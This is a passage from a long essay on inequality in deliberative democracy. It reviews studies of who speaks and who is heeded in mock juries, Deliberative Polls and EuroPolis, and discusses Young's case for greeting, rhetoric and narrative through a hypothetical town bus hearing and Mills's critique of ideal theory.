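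The coding was also rather noisy. When a second coder went through a tenth of the interruptions, the two coders agreed 79% of the time on whether an interruption was negative, a score of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mendelberg and colleagues reply that an effect has to be strong to show up through that much noise, which is right if the errors were random.

### Race in mock juries

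The largest body of evidence about race comes from *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, 2025), which uses recordings that other researchers made for a different purpose. Between 1999 and 2001, those researchers paid people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, to sit on six-person mock juries and decide how much a corporation should pay in punitive damages for harming somebody. In one case, a baldness cure had damaged a man's skin. Each juror privately wrote down a preferred penalty, and the jury then chose a foreperson and had up to half an hour to agree unanimously. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg obtained usable transcripts for 407 of these juries. For 147 of them, with 767 identified jurors, they could also match most of the words to the jurors who spoke them.

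White jurors spoke 141 more words than jurors of colour on average, a difference equal to 39% of what each juror would say if a typical discussion were divided evenly. White jurors also started speaking earlier, made their last remark closer to the decision, and named particular penalties more often, including their own. Juries chose 18% of the white jurors as forepersons and 7% of the jurors of colour. Neither differences in what people wanted nor education, income, age or gender explained the gap in speech.

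The average juror's preferred penalty came up about five times in a discussion. White jurors' preferences came up nearly one more time than those of jurors of colour, largely because white jurors mentioned their own more. When Elder and colleagues counted only mentions by other jurors, they found no overall racial gap in uptake, either by the rest of the jury or by the foreperson.

A racial gap did appear among dissenters. Jurors went on discussing a white juror's preference when it was far from the middle of the group, but mentioned it less when a juror of colour held a view equally far from the middle. Uptake matters most for dissenters, because people who already agree with the group lose little if nobody asks what they think. The researchers had planned in advance to look for racial gaps among dissenters, though not with this exact analysis. They also report that an earlier study of these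 juries, by an overlapping team, found that dissenters of colour moved the final decision much less than comparable white dissenters.

Mentions are a crude measure of consideration, since a jury may mention a figure only to ridicule it. Still, when juries were choosing a penalty on a scale from zero to eight, about 60% settled on the rating they had mentioned most. But popular ratings attract more mentions, so this correlation doesn't show that talking about a rating made people choose it.

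Jurors of all backgrounds discussed much the same subjects, with somewhat different emphasis. When Elder and colleagues used software to sort the talk into topics, the only one that differed by race concerned the foreperson's administrative chores. But jurors of colour were more likely to use words about harm, such as "suffer", and about fairness, while white jurors were more likely to use analytical terms and legal phrases from the case materials, such as "reckless disregard". These differences in wording seem to support Young's view that people in different social positions bring different perspectives and ways of speaking, though the overlap in topics can be used to argue against it. If jurors of colour speak less, the jury probably still discusses the injury, but may dwell on it less.

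An additional juror of colour did not measurably reduce the gap in speech. But only ten of the 407 juries had three or more jurors of colour, so the study cannot show what happens when people of colour are half the group or a majority. It also pooled Hispanic, Black and other minority jurors, who together made up 14% of participants. Because every jury had to be unanimous, the study cannot show whether unanimity reduced the racial gap compared with majority rule, only that a gap remained.

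The recordings are about 25 years old. Elder and colleagues think the patterns persist, and they cite research in which the interviewer's race affected Black respondents' survey answers as much in the 2010s as decades earlier, though this is only indirect evidence about juries. They call for replication in groups that meet naturally, which would also help show how closely an artificial jury resembles a town meeting.

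Including people can make a difference even when they do not have an equal voice. Elder and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Sommers that compared all-white mock juries with juries of four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated more carefully, and their white members were more likely to believe the defendant was innocent. A later study with a similar design reached somewhat different conclusions about the discussion of the facts.

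### Jurors who were satisfied

Surveys of real jurors are much more positive. *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation* (Hickerson and Gastil, 2008) sampled 3,312 people who had served on juries at two courthouses in Washington State in 2004. It asked them to rate their overall experience, their treatment by fellow jurors, the quality of the deliberation and the verdict. Between 1,055 and 1,261 jurors supplied enough information for each of the main analyses.

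Hickerson and Gastil reasoned that if Young and Sanders are right, women and people of lower status should be less satisfied. But sex, race, education, age and employment had no significant direct effect on any of the four ratings. Together with the type of case and the make-up of the jury, these characteristics explained less than 3% of the variation in each rating. Jurors were generally pleased with one another, rating their treatment by fellow jurors 4.16 out of 5 on average.

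Hickerson and Gastil found some exceptions in particular kinds of case. They had thought critics would expect trouble in trials for sexual crimes, and their regression table shows that women in those trials rated the deliberation lower relative to men. Their discussion of the results, however, describes these women as more satisfied. I would not put much weight on this finding in either direction, because they tested 28 such interactions and two were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

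Hickerson and Gastil also tested whether deliberation shuts out emotion. They found that 83% of women and 74% of men reported feeling some emotion, and concluded that the critics' worry may be overstated. But the question was about the trial, because the county judges had thought it too sensitive to ask about emotions during the deliberation. At the smaller courthouse, where the researchers could ask both questions, the answers were fairly closely related. Young's complaint, however, was that listeners discount people who show their feelings, not that deliberation stops people from having them. A juror can feel furious throughout a trial and take care to sound calm in the jury room.

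People who speak less and have less influence can be as satisfied as the rest of the group, partly because people judge an experience by what they expected. A woman who is used to men doing most of the talking at meetings may be pleasantly surprised to get three minutes. She may not notice that it was three rather than five, since hardly anybody keeps time. Fellow jurors can also be courteous without being influenced by her. They can let her finish, thank her warmly and then vote as they already intended to. Sanders anticipated some of this when she suggested that people whose views are disregarded may fail to notice.

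Hickerson and Gastil doubt that women were so used to subordination that they could not see it. They point out that women's ratings did not vary consistently with the number of men on the jury, as they might have if men's presence had greatly affected the women's experience. This is some evidence against the idea that women were suffering and hiding it, but weaker evidence against the idea that they did not know how much they spoke.

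Another possibility is that real juries are more equal than experimental groups. Real jurors have a defined task and know that somebody's liberty or money depends on it. Hickerson and Gastil cite a study by York and Cornwell (2006) in which real jurors, asked who had been most influential, were as likely to name a woman as a man, but more likely to name people who seemed upper-class. We can't tell from a satisfaction survey which of these explanations is right, because it doesn't record what anyone said.

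Satisfaction still matters in its own right. If women had left the jury room feeling humiliated, that would be a serious objection to jury deliberation, whatever the transcripts showed. But it would be a mistake to treat equal satisfaction as evidence of equal voice, as a council might if it judged the bus hearing by feedback forms.

### Deliberative Polls

Defenders of deliberation argue that juries and laboratory groups are the wrong places to test it, because no one moderates the discussion. Deliberative Polls have trained moderators who try to encourage everyone to take part.

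Siu's *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017) examined five American Deliberative Polls from 2002 to 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Siu is deputy director of the Stanford centre that keeps the data. She found no significant difference between men and women in how many words they spoke, how long they spoke or how many statements they made. Differences by income, age and race were inconsistent. In the discussions of health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 13 for white participants.

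Siu then asked whether groups moved towards the opinions of their more privileged members. If those members had no extra influence, about half the groups should move towards them and half away. On average across the polls, 51.5% of groups moved towards the men's average opinion, 52.6% towards that of people with higher incomes, 54.2% towards that of the more educated and 48.4% towards that of white participants. These averages are all close to half, although in one poll 71% of groups moved towards the more educated. The people who talked most did not draw others towards their views either, whereas in the experimental groups those who talked more were more likely to be named as influential.

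Siu also found that groups with more white members and groups with more educated members gave fewer reasons for their statements. This contradicts the expectation that disadvantaged people will struggle to argue in the approved way. Siu suggests that people with high status may feel less need to justify themselves, much as Levine observed about autocrats. But she compared groups, so the result doesn't show which members gave the reasons. White participants may have explained themselves more when they had to persuade people unlike themselves.

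Siu concludes that privilege has little effect on participation and none on influence in well-structured deliberation, but her data are too limited to rule out an effect on influence. Transcripts from three of the five polls did not identify individual speakers, so her analysis of whether talkative people had more influence rests on two polls, and her results on income and speaking time rest on one. Still, the evidence shows no sign of the consistent domination that critics would predict.

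Moderation is the obvious explanation, but these polls also differ from the experiments in other ways. Participants in a Deliberative Poll do not have to reach a collective decision, so nobody needs to win. Four of the five polls took place online by voice alone, with icons in place of faces, which would have hidden many signs of status, although not accents. Researchers would have to assign moderators to some groups and not to others to find out what moderators contribute.

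EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll, brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009 to discuss migration and climate change, with simultaneous translation. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) coded 944 speeches on migration by 163 people in 13 of the 25 groups. They scored participants on whether they had done each of six things at least once: developed a well-justified argument, appealed to the common good, shown explicit respect for someone else's argument, shown explicit respect for migrants, asked a question, or told a personal story. A tenth of participants did all six.

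Women and men scored about equally. Working-class participants scored lower overall, but the difference came from those living in Central, Eastern and Southern Europe. Working-class Western Europeans did as well as other Western Europeans. In the discussions that Gerber and colleagues coded, no working-class participant from Central or Eastern Europe developed a well-justified argument. They suspect that the reason is inexperience with European politics more than a difference in speech culture. They relied on translations for many of these speeches, but found no sign that translation affected the scores.

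The index measures how well people meet a particular standard of deliberation, with some allowance for stories. A low score could mean that a person argues badly, or that she makes her point in a way the standard does not reward. Young would say the second is often true, and the scores do not rule it out. The study suggests that fluency in this kind of discussion differs by class and region, even with moderators and briefing materials. That supports one premise of her argument, though not as it applies to gender.

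Participants changed their views on immigration more in groups that offered better-justified arguments, but the changes were not consistently in one direction. This is encouraging for people who hope that reasons influence views in deliberation. It also means that inequality in who gives the reasons could matter, although comparing whole groups cannot show who persuaded whom.

Low scorers were somewhat more likely to say that they had kept thoughts to themselves because they feared how others would react. The correlation was modest (−0.28), but it shows that people will report holding back if asked directly. A general question about satisfaction may miss this, so "Was there anything you decided not to say?" would be a better question for a council's feedback form than "How satisfied were you with the meeting?"

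### Style or speaker?

People who worry about inequality in deliberation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The first, unequal voice, is that some people speak less, or at less important moments. We can test this with a stopwatch and a transcript. The second, unequal uptake, is that others give less consideration to what some people say or want, even when those people speak. Testing this requires a record of how the others respond. The third is that listeners are biased against a style of speech, so they would take the same point less seriously if someone made it angrily, tentatively or as a story.

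Bias against a style of speaking is the least tested of these, although it is central to Young's argument. The studies of talking time did not vary how people spoke. Elder and colleagues found that white jurors used more legal language, but did not examine whether other jurors heeded them more because of it. A proper test would keep the content the same and change the delivery. An actor might present the same facts in favour of the night bus to two audiences, speaking calmly and in general terms to one and hesitantly or angrily to the other. Actors of different sexes, races and accents would then have to repeat both versions, because listeners might be reacting to the speaker rather than the style. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that participants find it difficult or impossible to "unsee" what other people's self-presentation tells them.

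Some experiments by Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay (2019), which Elder and colleagues summarise, come close to this design. Participants read messages that supposedly came from fellow mock jurors, including a holdout who disagreed with everyone else. The holdout's arguments were always the same, but only some holdouts expressed anger. Anger reduced the influence of women but not men, and of Black holdouts but not white ones.

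Women and Black people were penalized for showing anger, but white men were not. A general distrust of anger doesn't explain this, because it would have penalized white men too. Nor does a general tendency to discount women and Black people, because then staying calm would not have helped them. The pattern suggests that Young and Sanders each identified part of the problem. It also makes training in calm argument seem a partial remedy at best, since it would ask some people to control their anger while others remained free to show it.

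These experiments tested only anger, and participants reacted to messages without joining a real discussion. Hesitation and storytelling need separate tests, and separating the styles may be difficult. In EuroPolis, the people who gave the best-developed arguments were also more likely to tell personal stories.

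## What do greeting, rhetoric and narrative add to argument?

Young's remedy for internal exclusion was communicative democracy, in which people contribute to a discussion by greeting the others, moving them or telling them a story, even if they make no argument.

A dispute in Taiwan shows the problem she had in mind. The Japanese colonial government built the Losheng Sanatorium to confine people with leprosy, and in 1993 planners chose the site for a metro depot. Many of the elderly residents refused to move. Officials invited their representatives to meetings and let them speak. 吳 (2022) reports in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, an article on modes of communication in deliberation, that most of them did not present their demands as ordered arguments, and that what they said had little effect on the plans. Workers demolished part of the sanatorium in 2007 and 2008. In 2014 the authorities listed it as a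 historic site, which suggests that the residents' objections had merit.

### Greeting

Greeting, or public acknowledgement, covers the words and gestures people use to recognise one another in a political discussion, such as names, handshakes, thanks and a little small talk. It adds no information about the issue, but it acknowledges the people being addressed, which an argument can fail to do. Jaeger, reviewing *Inclusion and Democracy*, notes that Young drew here on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's account of how one person recognises another. Chambers recalls wondering, on first reading the book, what greeting had to do with the serious business of democracy. Young persuaded her that exchanging reasons has little effect unless participants acknowledge the people they hope to persuade.

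Young illustrates the absence of greeting with the American debate over welfare reform between 1992 and 1996. The policy affected low-income single mothers more directly than anyone else, yet many speakers discussed them only in the third person, as a problem group whose behaviour the right measures would change. Even if the speakers had been polite and used sound statistics, the mothers would have had little reason to trust a discussion that did not address them.

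Greeting most obviously fails when it is insincere. Young answered that other participants can point this out. 吳 thinks that even an insincere greeting is better than none, because it improves the atmosphere. That may be true between equals, but it is doubtful at the bus hearing. The chair who thanks the cleaner and then returns to the cost per passenger has greeted her properly, and his good manners make it harder for her to complain. Asking her a question would be a better sign of acknowledgement.

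### Rhetoric

Rhetoric is the way a speaker fits a claim to a particular audience. For Young, it includes tone of voice, jokes, metaphors, visible things such as banners, and appeals to what listeners already value or remember. Gormley, in *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn*, stresses that Young found rhetoric in all speech, so no one argues without it. An official who reads out figures in a level voice, from a slide with the town's crest on it, is also using rhetoric, in a style that happens to suit his audience.

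Rhetoric can make people listen to a claim they would otherwise have ignored. In 1993 Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, spoke against renewing a patent on an insignia that included the Confederate flag. Gutmann and Thompson, whom Gormley quotes, describe her "oratory of impassioned tears and shouts" and say it reached senators whom calmer speech had not.

It can also help people get from weighing options to choosing one. Krause's *How Deliberation Feels* cites studies of patients with damage to brain regions associated with feeling. These patients can often reason well about the pros and cons of each option, but they cannot settle on one. If Krause is right that practical reasoning depends on feeling, the cost per passenger moves a councillor only because she already cares about something, such as the town's debts. A rule against appeals to feeling would then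 still leave plenty of feeling in the hearing, mostly among those who can make their case without mentioning it.

A Taiwanese example shows how closely a speaker can fit an appeal to an audience. In May 2019, the day before the legislature voted on same-sex marriage, the premier, Su Tseng-chang, addressed legislators from his own party. As 吳 recounts, he reminded them of the people who had taken risks to found the party, and said that when later generations asked where they had stood, they could say they had cast a crucial vote under great pressure. The bill passed, though Su's party had a majority, so the speech may not have changed the result. But it gave wavering members a reason to act on what many of them probably already believed.

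Rhetoric may do less for excluded people than Young hoped. Michael Neblo, whom 吳 cites, warns that people with little schooling may be at the same disadvantage in rhetoric as in argument, and 吳 suspects that people who are good at one are mostly good at the other. Listeners may also think less of a speaker who shows strong feeling. When a kindergarten director in Taichung fought a redevelopment scheme with emotional posts and by throwing paint at the city government's offices, a commentator asked whether rational discussion was really so hard. A court later sentenced the head of the development company to five and a half years in prison, in a case about sham landowners and false compensation claims.

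### Narrative

In narrative, a speaker makes a point by telling what happened to her or to people like her. Young thought narrative could do several things that argument does badly.

Narrative can reveal a harm that has no accepted name. Until the 1970s women had no common term for sexual harassment. A woman could describe what her boss had done, but she could not easily say which rule he had broken. Young argues that women came to see a shared wrong by telling such stories to one another, and only then named it and argued for laws against it. Philosophers call this kind of gap hermeneutical injustice. In such cases people have to tell the story first, because they do not yet have the word they need to make the argument. The feminist consciousness-raising groups of the period worked in much this way. *What kind of dialogue do we need?*, a chapter on dialogue and gender ethics, urges deliberative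 democrats to take these groups seriously again, despite the scepticism of the political theorist John Dryzek.

Narrative can also explain a value to people who do not share it. Young's example is the Lakota, who tell other people in South Dakota stories about why the Black Hills matter so much to them. "This land is sacred to us" is a legitimate premise in an argument, but a listener who has never held any land sacred may mistake it for a bargaining position.

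Lastly, stories let people in different social positions pool what they know about how their society works. This may be the most useful function for a council, because it can help even people who have no particular sympathy for the teller.

A story, however, describes a single case, so listeners can't tell from it how common the problem is. A vivid speaker with a rare problem may get more help than a dull speaker with a common one.

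### The bus hearing, held twice

Suppose the council holds its hearing about the night bus twice, under different rules. At the first hearing the chair admits only general arguments, so each speaker has to offer a proposal, a principle and some evidence. The officials give the cost per passenger. A homeowner says that the bus wakes people at four in the morning and that the town should not spend so much on so few. A cleaner says that the town owes night workers a safe way home. The chair asks how many assaults the police have recorded on the ring road. The answer is none, and an official suggests a subsidised taxi.

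At the second hearing the chair greets the cleaners by name and asks when they finish work. One of them puts a torch on the table and tells the homeowners, "You hear the bus. We hear the lorries." A councillor asks what she means. She describes a night last winter when the bus did not come. The pavement ends at the roundabout, so she walked in the road with the torch, talking to her sister on the phone the whole way. She has never reported anything because there has been no incident to report.

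The second cleaner says she would not use the taxi because seven women ride home on that bus, and the driver waits at each stop until he sees a door open. Then a homeowner says that he could sleep through a passing bus, but this one stands under his window for a quarter of an hour with its engine running. The second cleaner tells him that the bus is waiting for them because their shift moved back fifteen minutes in the spring. One of the officials admits that nobody changed the timetable.

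| Subject | On the record with general arguments only | Added when all three modes count |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The bus wakes people at four | The engine idles because the timetable is out of date |
| Safety | Night workers need a safe way home; police have recorded no assaults | The pavement ends at the roundabout, so people walk in the road |
| Taxi | It would cost less than the bus | The women look after one another on the bus and would lose that |

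The greeting led to the fact about shifts, and the torch prompted a councillor's question. The police figures have no category for the harm of walking along the ring road, and the officials had not thought to include the value of company on the bus. It took three people to explain the idling engine, because the homeowner knew about the noise, the cleaner about the shift and the official about the timetable.

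Every entry in the right-hand column could serve as a premise in an ordinary argument, and a good survey might have turned up one or two of them. But the cleaner didn't realise that the missing pavement was evidence until somebody asked about the lorries, and a passenger survey wouldn't ask about engine noise in other people's bedrooms. The council may still close the route, because none of this makes the bus much cheaper, but it now knows that it could let the homeowners sleep by changing the timetable.

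### Manipulation and deceit

Young knew that real discussions differ from the second hearing, where everybody tells the truth and every story turns out to matter. She accepted that stories can be false, misleading or self-deceiving, and that they can reinforce stereotypes. According to 吳, she replied that argument has the same fault, since experts and politicians often use impressive statistics to support weak conclusions. The remedy in both cases is for listeners to question what they have heard.

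Twenty people in a room can question a speaker, but a crowd at a rally can't. *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* raises the problem, which goes back to Plato, that the mass public may be unable to deliberate at all because it cannot hold a dialogue. 吳 therefore adds minimum standards for rhetoric. Speakers should not knowingly say anything false or hurt people who are already suffering, and they should connect any special demand to a general principle.

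Stories are also harder to question than statistics, because asking a woman whether she was really so frightened is unkind in a way that asking an official for his sources is not. It helps to separate three questions. The council can take her word about what happened to her unless it has reason to doubt it, check how often it happens to others with a count of people on the ring road, and argue with everybody else about what the town should do.

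吳 adopts three aims for stories from André Bächtiger and other deliberative theorists. A story should supply relevant information that would otherwise be lost, give a hearing to people at an unfair disadvantage, or build the trust and respect that discussion needs. It has to meet only one of these aims, but 吳 gives relevance priority because an audience will stop listening to reminiscences that have nothing to do with the subject. Relevance is a reasonable standard for judging a story afterwards, but using it to interrupt a speaker would do harm, because nobody at the hearing could have seen how the driver's habits related to the homeowners' sleep until the end of the story.

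### Can a law rest on a story?

The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib, writing in the same 1996 volume as Young, objected that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong to the informal communication of everyday life and should not become the official language of legislatures and courts. A law applies to everyone, including people who did not hear the speech or were not moved by it, so its makers have to justify it with reasons that the public can share and examine. Otherwise the law will seem arbitrary to anyone who does not respond to the story behind it.

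Benhabib is right about justification. "We kept the bus because of what the woman with the torch told us" is no use to a resident of another estate who also wants a bus. That resident could appeal to a reason such as "The town will run a service wherever night workers have no safe route on foot." But Young can agree, because she requires participants to present their demands as claims about justice, and 吳 argues that stories often supply the premises of a larger argument. Benhabib's point limits only what the council may write in its decision, so the council is still free to listen to anything beforehand.

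Someone, usually an official, then has to turn the stories into reasons. A story about seven women seeing each other safely home may appear in the minutes as "some passengers expressed a preference for the existing service". The cleaners should see the draft before the council votes on it.

### Dryzek's tests

In a 2000 book, Dryzek proposed to admit all these modes of speech on two conditions, which he also applied to argument. Communication must not coerce or threaten anyone, and it must connect the particular to the general.

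Any mode can fail the first test. A greeting fails if the cleaner's manager says hello to her by name from the front row in a tone that reminds her who sets her shifts. A story can fail if a group pressures its members to tell the approved version. Argument can fail too. Scudder (2015) quotes Dryzek on the charge that rational argument can be "coercive and exclusive", and a council lawyer who answers a nervous speaker by listing statutes may well be trying to silence her.

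The second test rules out a story that is only about the teller. It also rules out an argument that applies only to a special case, such as a homeowner's detailed proof that closing the route would suit number fourteen. The test seems fair if the chair or another participant may state the general principle that the cleaner's walk illustrates. If she must state it herself on the spot, the test is simply a demand for argument in another form.

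Gormley objects that Dryzek still treated rhetoric as a supplement at this stage, since he wrote that rational argument "always has to be central". Gutmann and Thompson likewise call Moseley Braun's speech a "nondeliberative" step that provoked deliberation. Gormley thinks this leaves excluded people as excluded as before, because others still treat what they say as a preliminary to the real discussion. Gormley prefers Aristotle's view that rhetoric includes finding and presenting the arguments that can persuade a given audience. This is closer to the view of Young, who also refused to separate what people say from how they say it.

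By 2010 Dryzek had come to doubt that any test of a single speech would be adequate. He considered preferring "bridging" rhetoric, which reaches people unlike the speaker, to "bonding" rhetoric, which rallies those who already agree. Martin Luther King's appeals to the Declaration of Independence, which many white Americans revered, are a model of bridging. But Dryzek warned that preferring bridging rhetoric can mislead. Su's speech illustrates why, since he was addressing his own party on behalf of a minority.

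Dryzek proposed asking instead whether a piece of rhetoric helps the whole system of public discussion work. He applied this test to Pauline Hanson, an Australian politician who, he said, was "not averse to racial stereotyping". He concluded that her campaigns had left the country more deliberative, because views that people had ignored or taken for granted came into the open, where others could answer them. Gormley replies that the people Hanson targeted had no good reason to accept this trade-off. Gormley cites research by Tyler on extreme rhetoric about Travellers and Gypsies in Britain in the lead-up to the 2011 mass eviction from Dale Farm in Essex. The rhetoric produced new alliances in their defence but also contributed to intimidation and violence against them.

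Gormley's reply seems right, because Young complained that discussion harmed particular people, and adding up the benefits to everybody else does not answer that complaint. Dryzek's earlier ban on coercion deals with Hanson better than his later test does, provided the ban is widened to cover speech that degrades people who are already badly treated.

### Stories that trap the teller

Inviting stories can create a new inequality, in which some people supply experiences and others decide what they mean. The cleaner tells her story, the audience applauds, and the officials then discuss the options among themselves. Listeners can also use her story against her. A councillor might point out that she has always got home safely, or ask why she took a job with such hours. And if she would rather not describe her worst night in front of her manager, the invitation begins to look like a condition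 of taking part.

Argument also carries a risk for excluded speakers. Welsh, whom Gormley quotes, warns them against "taking the bait" by answering an opponent in the opponent's exact terms. For example, a cleaner who disputes the cost per passenger has more or less accepted that cost per passenger is the question.

Communicative democracy doesn't require anyone to tell a story, so the best safeguard is to let people choose whether to tell one. The chair could ask the officials when they last took the night bus, and ask the cleaners what they think of the officials' figures as well as how they get home.

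### Storytelling in actual forums

In a case study of citizens' forums, which 吳 summarises, Laura Black sorted the stories participants told. Some introduced the teller and her connection to a place, usually near the start. Others described an unfinished change and offered no solution. When participants disagreed, they often told stories that contained an argument, to win over the other side or to strengthen agreement within their own group. This supports Young against theorists who thought stories were merely personal, since participants used many of them to give reasons.

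The Taiwanese sociologist Fan Yun found that women told stories more often than men in deliberative forums, and that Hakka and indigenous participants told them more often than members of the two other main ethnic groups. A forum that disregards stories will therefore disregard some groups more than others.

But people from disadvantaged groups did not always need stories to be effective. Lin Kuo-ming, another Taiwanese scholar, analysed six citizens' conferences that relied mainly on argument. Speaking time differed by sex and education, but women and less educated participants did no worse than others at giving reasons or getting their views into the conclusions, and women's views were included more often than men's. Lin credits the moderators and the briefing materials. 吳 accepts the results but doubts that they carry over to ordinary politics, which has neither.

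In *Just Talk*, Polletta (2007) studied public forums held after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants had their own ideas of good discussion, different from the organisers', which helped them refine their opinions and agree across their differences. They also saw less conflict between deliberating and campaigning than theorists do. In earlier work on online discussions about rebuilding the World Trade Center site, Polletta and John Lee found that stories helped people put forward unfamiliar views, partly because a story leaves its moral open and so invites a reply. But participants tended not to tell stories when they thought the subject was technical or a matter of policy. This is a serious limitation, because stories may drop out just when the group gets to the decision.

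These studies show who tells stories and what the stories do in a conversation, but none establishes that listeners give a person's claim more weight because she presents it as a story.

### How deliberative theory changed

Deliberative theorists incorporated much of this criticism. In their introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy* (2018), Bächtiger, Dryzek, Mansbridge and colleagues define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" about matters of common concern, a definition that does not mention argument. They say that theorists have largely replaced the ideal of giving "reasons" with one of offering "relevant considerations", which may be more emotional than rational, and they present this as a better ideal rather than a concession to people's failure to meet the old one.

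They also think the criticism was sometimes unfair. Habermas later wrote that feelings play roughly the role in moral justification that perceptions play in factual claims, and Cohen had meant "reasons" fairly broadly. Krause is less satisfied with Cohen, who excludes a speaker's motives from the reasons that count. On his view, "I oppose the war because my brother is a soldier" explains a position but doesn't justify it. Krause replies that something is a reason for others when they share the concern behind it. Many people have a brother, or a sister they would not want walking on the ring road. The same test can be used for feelings. A homeowner's contempt for cleaners fails it because the cleaners could not share that concern.

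Beauvais (2020), in *Deliberation and Non-Deliberative Communication*, does not think a broader definition is an improvement. She keeps "deliberation" for talk about collective issues in which people give one another reasons, in whatever style. Like Sanders, she thinks people need some respect for one another before they can deliberate. Where there is none, she thinks more deliberation makes the problem worse. Other kinds of talk, including talk about private life unrelated to politics, may have to build that respect first. On this account, tea and conversation before the bus hearing might help the cleaners more than another hour of the hearing.

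Her distinction also protects the duty to give reasons, which the broad definition puts at risk. An employee who disagrees with her employer's political opinions can ask "why?", but he can laugh and change the subject. If deliberation means any communication that involves reflection, a council could hear every cleaner's story, reflect on it sincerely and close the route without explanation, and it would still have deliberated. Adding modes of speech helps the people who address the council, but the council still owes them reasons.

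The change therefore settles the narrower complaint, that deliberative theory had no place for greeting, rhetoric and stories. It does much less about Sanders's complaint, because a homeowner who stopped listening when the cleaner stood up will not start listening just because the definition of deliberation now includes her way of speaking.

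## Does ideal theory hide oppression?

A believer in idealized deliberation could accept every finding about juries and small groups without changing the theory. Cohen stipulates that his participants have equal power. If white jurors in Phoenix talked more than jurors of colour, their juries fell short of the ideal, and the ideal helps explain what was wrong with them. On this view, we cannot learn what people with equal power would agree to by studying people who lack it.

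Charles Mills (1951–2021), a Jamaican philosopher who taught in the United States, thought that philosophers were too comfortable with this kind of answer. The Nation's *Can Charles Mills Save Liberal Philosophy From Itself?* recounts that he studied the concept of ideology in Marx and Engels as a doctoral student. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), he applied that concept to his own profession, arguing that philosophers who start from a society of equals and leave actual domination for later help to hide that domination. His main target was Rawls, so some of his criticisms fit Cohen and Habermas better than others do.

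### Two ways to simplify and two kinds of model

Mills relied on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction, which leaves a feature out of a description, and idealization, which adds a false feature that improves on reality. If the minutes of the bus hearing read "Fourteen residents discussed the route", they would be abstracting, because they would omit the fact that twelve were homeowners and two were cleaners. If the minutes added "as equals", they would be idealizing. Every theory has to abstract, since a description that omitted nothing would be as complicated as the world itself. O'Neill and Mills thought abstraction was the safer way to simplify because it adds no falsehoods.

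Mills also distinguished models that describe, in simplified form, how a thing actually works from models that show how it should work. The cleaners' rule of thumb that the last bus comes ten minutes late is a model of the first kind, and the printed timetable is a model of the second. There is nothing wrong with printing a timetable, but it would be a mistake to use it to work out how long the cleaners stand in the cold. Mills thought ideal theorists made this sort of mistake. *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (Brännmark, 2025) quotes him describing them as relying on idealization "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual".

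### Six features of ideal theory

Mills listed six features that ideal theories typically have, though a theory may have some without the others. Each has a counterpart in idealized deliberation:

- An idealized social ontology, meaning a picture of what society consists of. Mills's ideal theorists see "abstract and undifferentiated equal atomic individuals". Idealized deliberators are likewise speakers with an equal say, whereas at the bus hearing the cleaners' manager is sitting in the front row.
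- Idealized capacities. The participants have full information and can follow any argument to the end. A cleaner with a shift to start does not have time to read forty pages of transport figures.
- Silence on oppression. The imagined discussion begins when everyone sits down, and the theory has little to say about how one of them came to own a house and another to clean offices at night.
- Ideal institutions. The chair, the agenda and the minutes all work as they should. So does the family, since nobody in the imagined discussion has to stay at home with the children.
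- An idealized cognitive sphere. Self-interest may bias people, but no dominant ideology does, and differences in experience do not stop them from understanding one another. Mills's later work on who gets believed, and why, develops this point.
- Strict compliance. Everybody acts justly. In a discussion, this means that they say what they think and abide by the result.

Rawls's parties behind the veil fit most of this description, but the participants in Cohen's and Habermas's procedures fit it less well. Habermas's participants speak from their own different lives, so they are hardly undifferentiated. Cohen is not silent on oppression, since he discusses slavery. Participants in either procedure could also put past wrongs on the agenda.

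The idealized capacities, the idealized cognitive sphere and strict compliance do fit them. The experiments on angry holdouts suggest that real audiences are far from the idealized cognitive sphere.

### Is idealization the fault?

The line between abstraction and idealization may not separate good theories from bad ones. The first version of the minutes contains nothing false, yet it hides the cleaners as thoroughly as the second. As Brännmark notes, Mills recognised that moving from idealization to abstraction does not guarantee a better theory, and that one that merely omitted race, gender and class would be little improvement. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, adds that somebody has to judge whose experiences and interests matter, and that power influences that judgement.

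Idealization can also expose injustice. One of Brännmark's examples is the work of Cailin O'Connor, who builds formal models of how unfair conventions arise between groups. In some of these models, agents from a large group and a small group bargain repeatedly over a resource. Members of the small group meet members of the large group more often than the reverse, so they adapt sooner, which can mean learning to settle for less. These agents are simpler than any real person, but because O'Connor gave them no prejudice, prejudice cannot explain the unequal result.

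An idealized bus hearing could be useful in the same way. Suppose everyone listened to the cleaners with perfect fairness, and then each person voted in their own interest. The cleaners would still lose twelve votes to two, which would show that fair listening was not enough to protect them.

Leif Hancox-Li argued in 2017 that critics of ideal theory had misunderstood what models do. Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, takes up the argument and calls the neglected step "model-to-world inference". Strictly speaking, a model is not a claim about the actual world, and the mistake usually lies in the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, a theorist can suppose that everyone at a town hearing had equal power without claiming that they did. It would be a bad inference to conclude that the town's actual decision was fair because everyone had a chance to speak.

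*Idealization and abstraction* (2021), a paper in the philosophy of science, ties idealization to what the person doing it knows and intends, partly to distinguish it from error. On that account, Cohen idealizes when he stipulates equal power, because he knows that real people do not have it. A council chair who sincerely believes that everyone at his hearing was equal is mistaken rather than idealizing.

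Hancox-Li's account of models is a good answer to the charge that ideal theories are false, but it gives theorists rather little responsibility for how people use their models. If most people who use a model draw the same bad conclusion from it, its designer should warn them or build a different one. Mills could accept everything Hancox-Li says about models and still complain that philosophers spent decades offering ideal models without mentioning how far real societies fall short of them.

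### Repairing past wrongs

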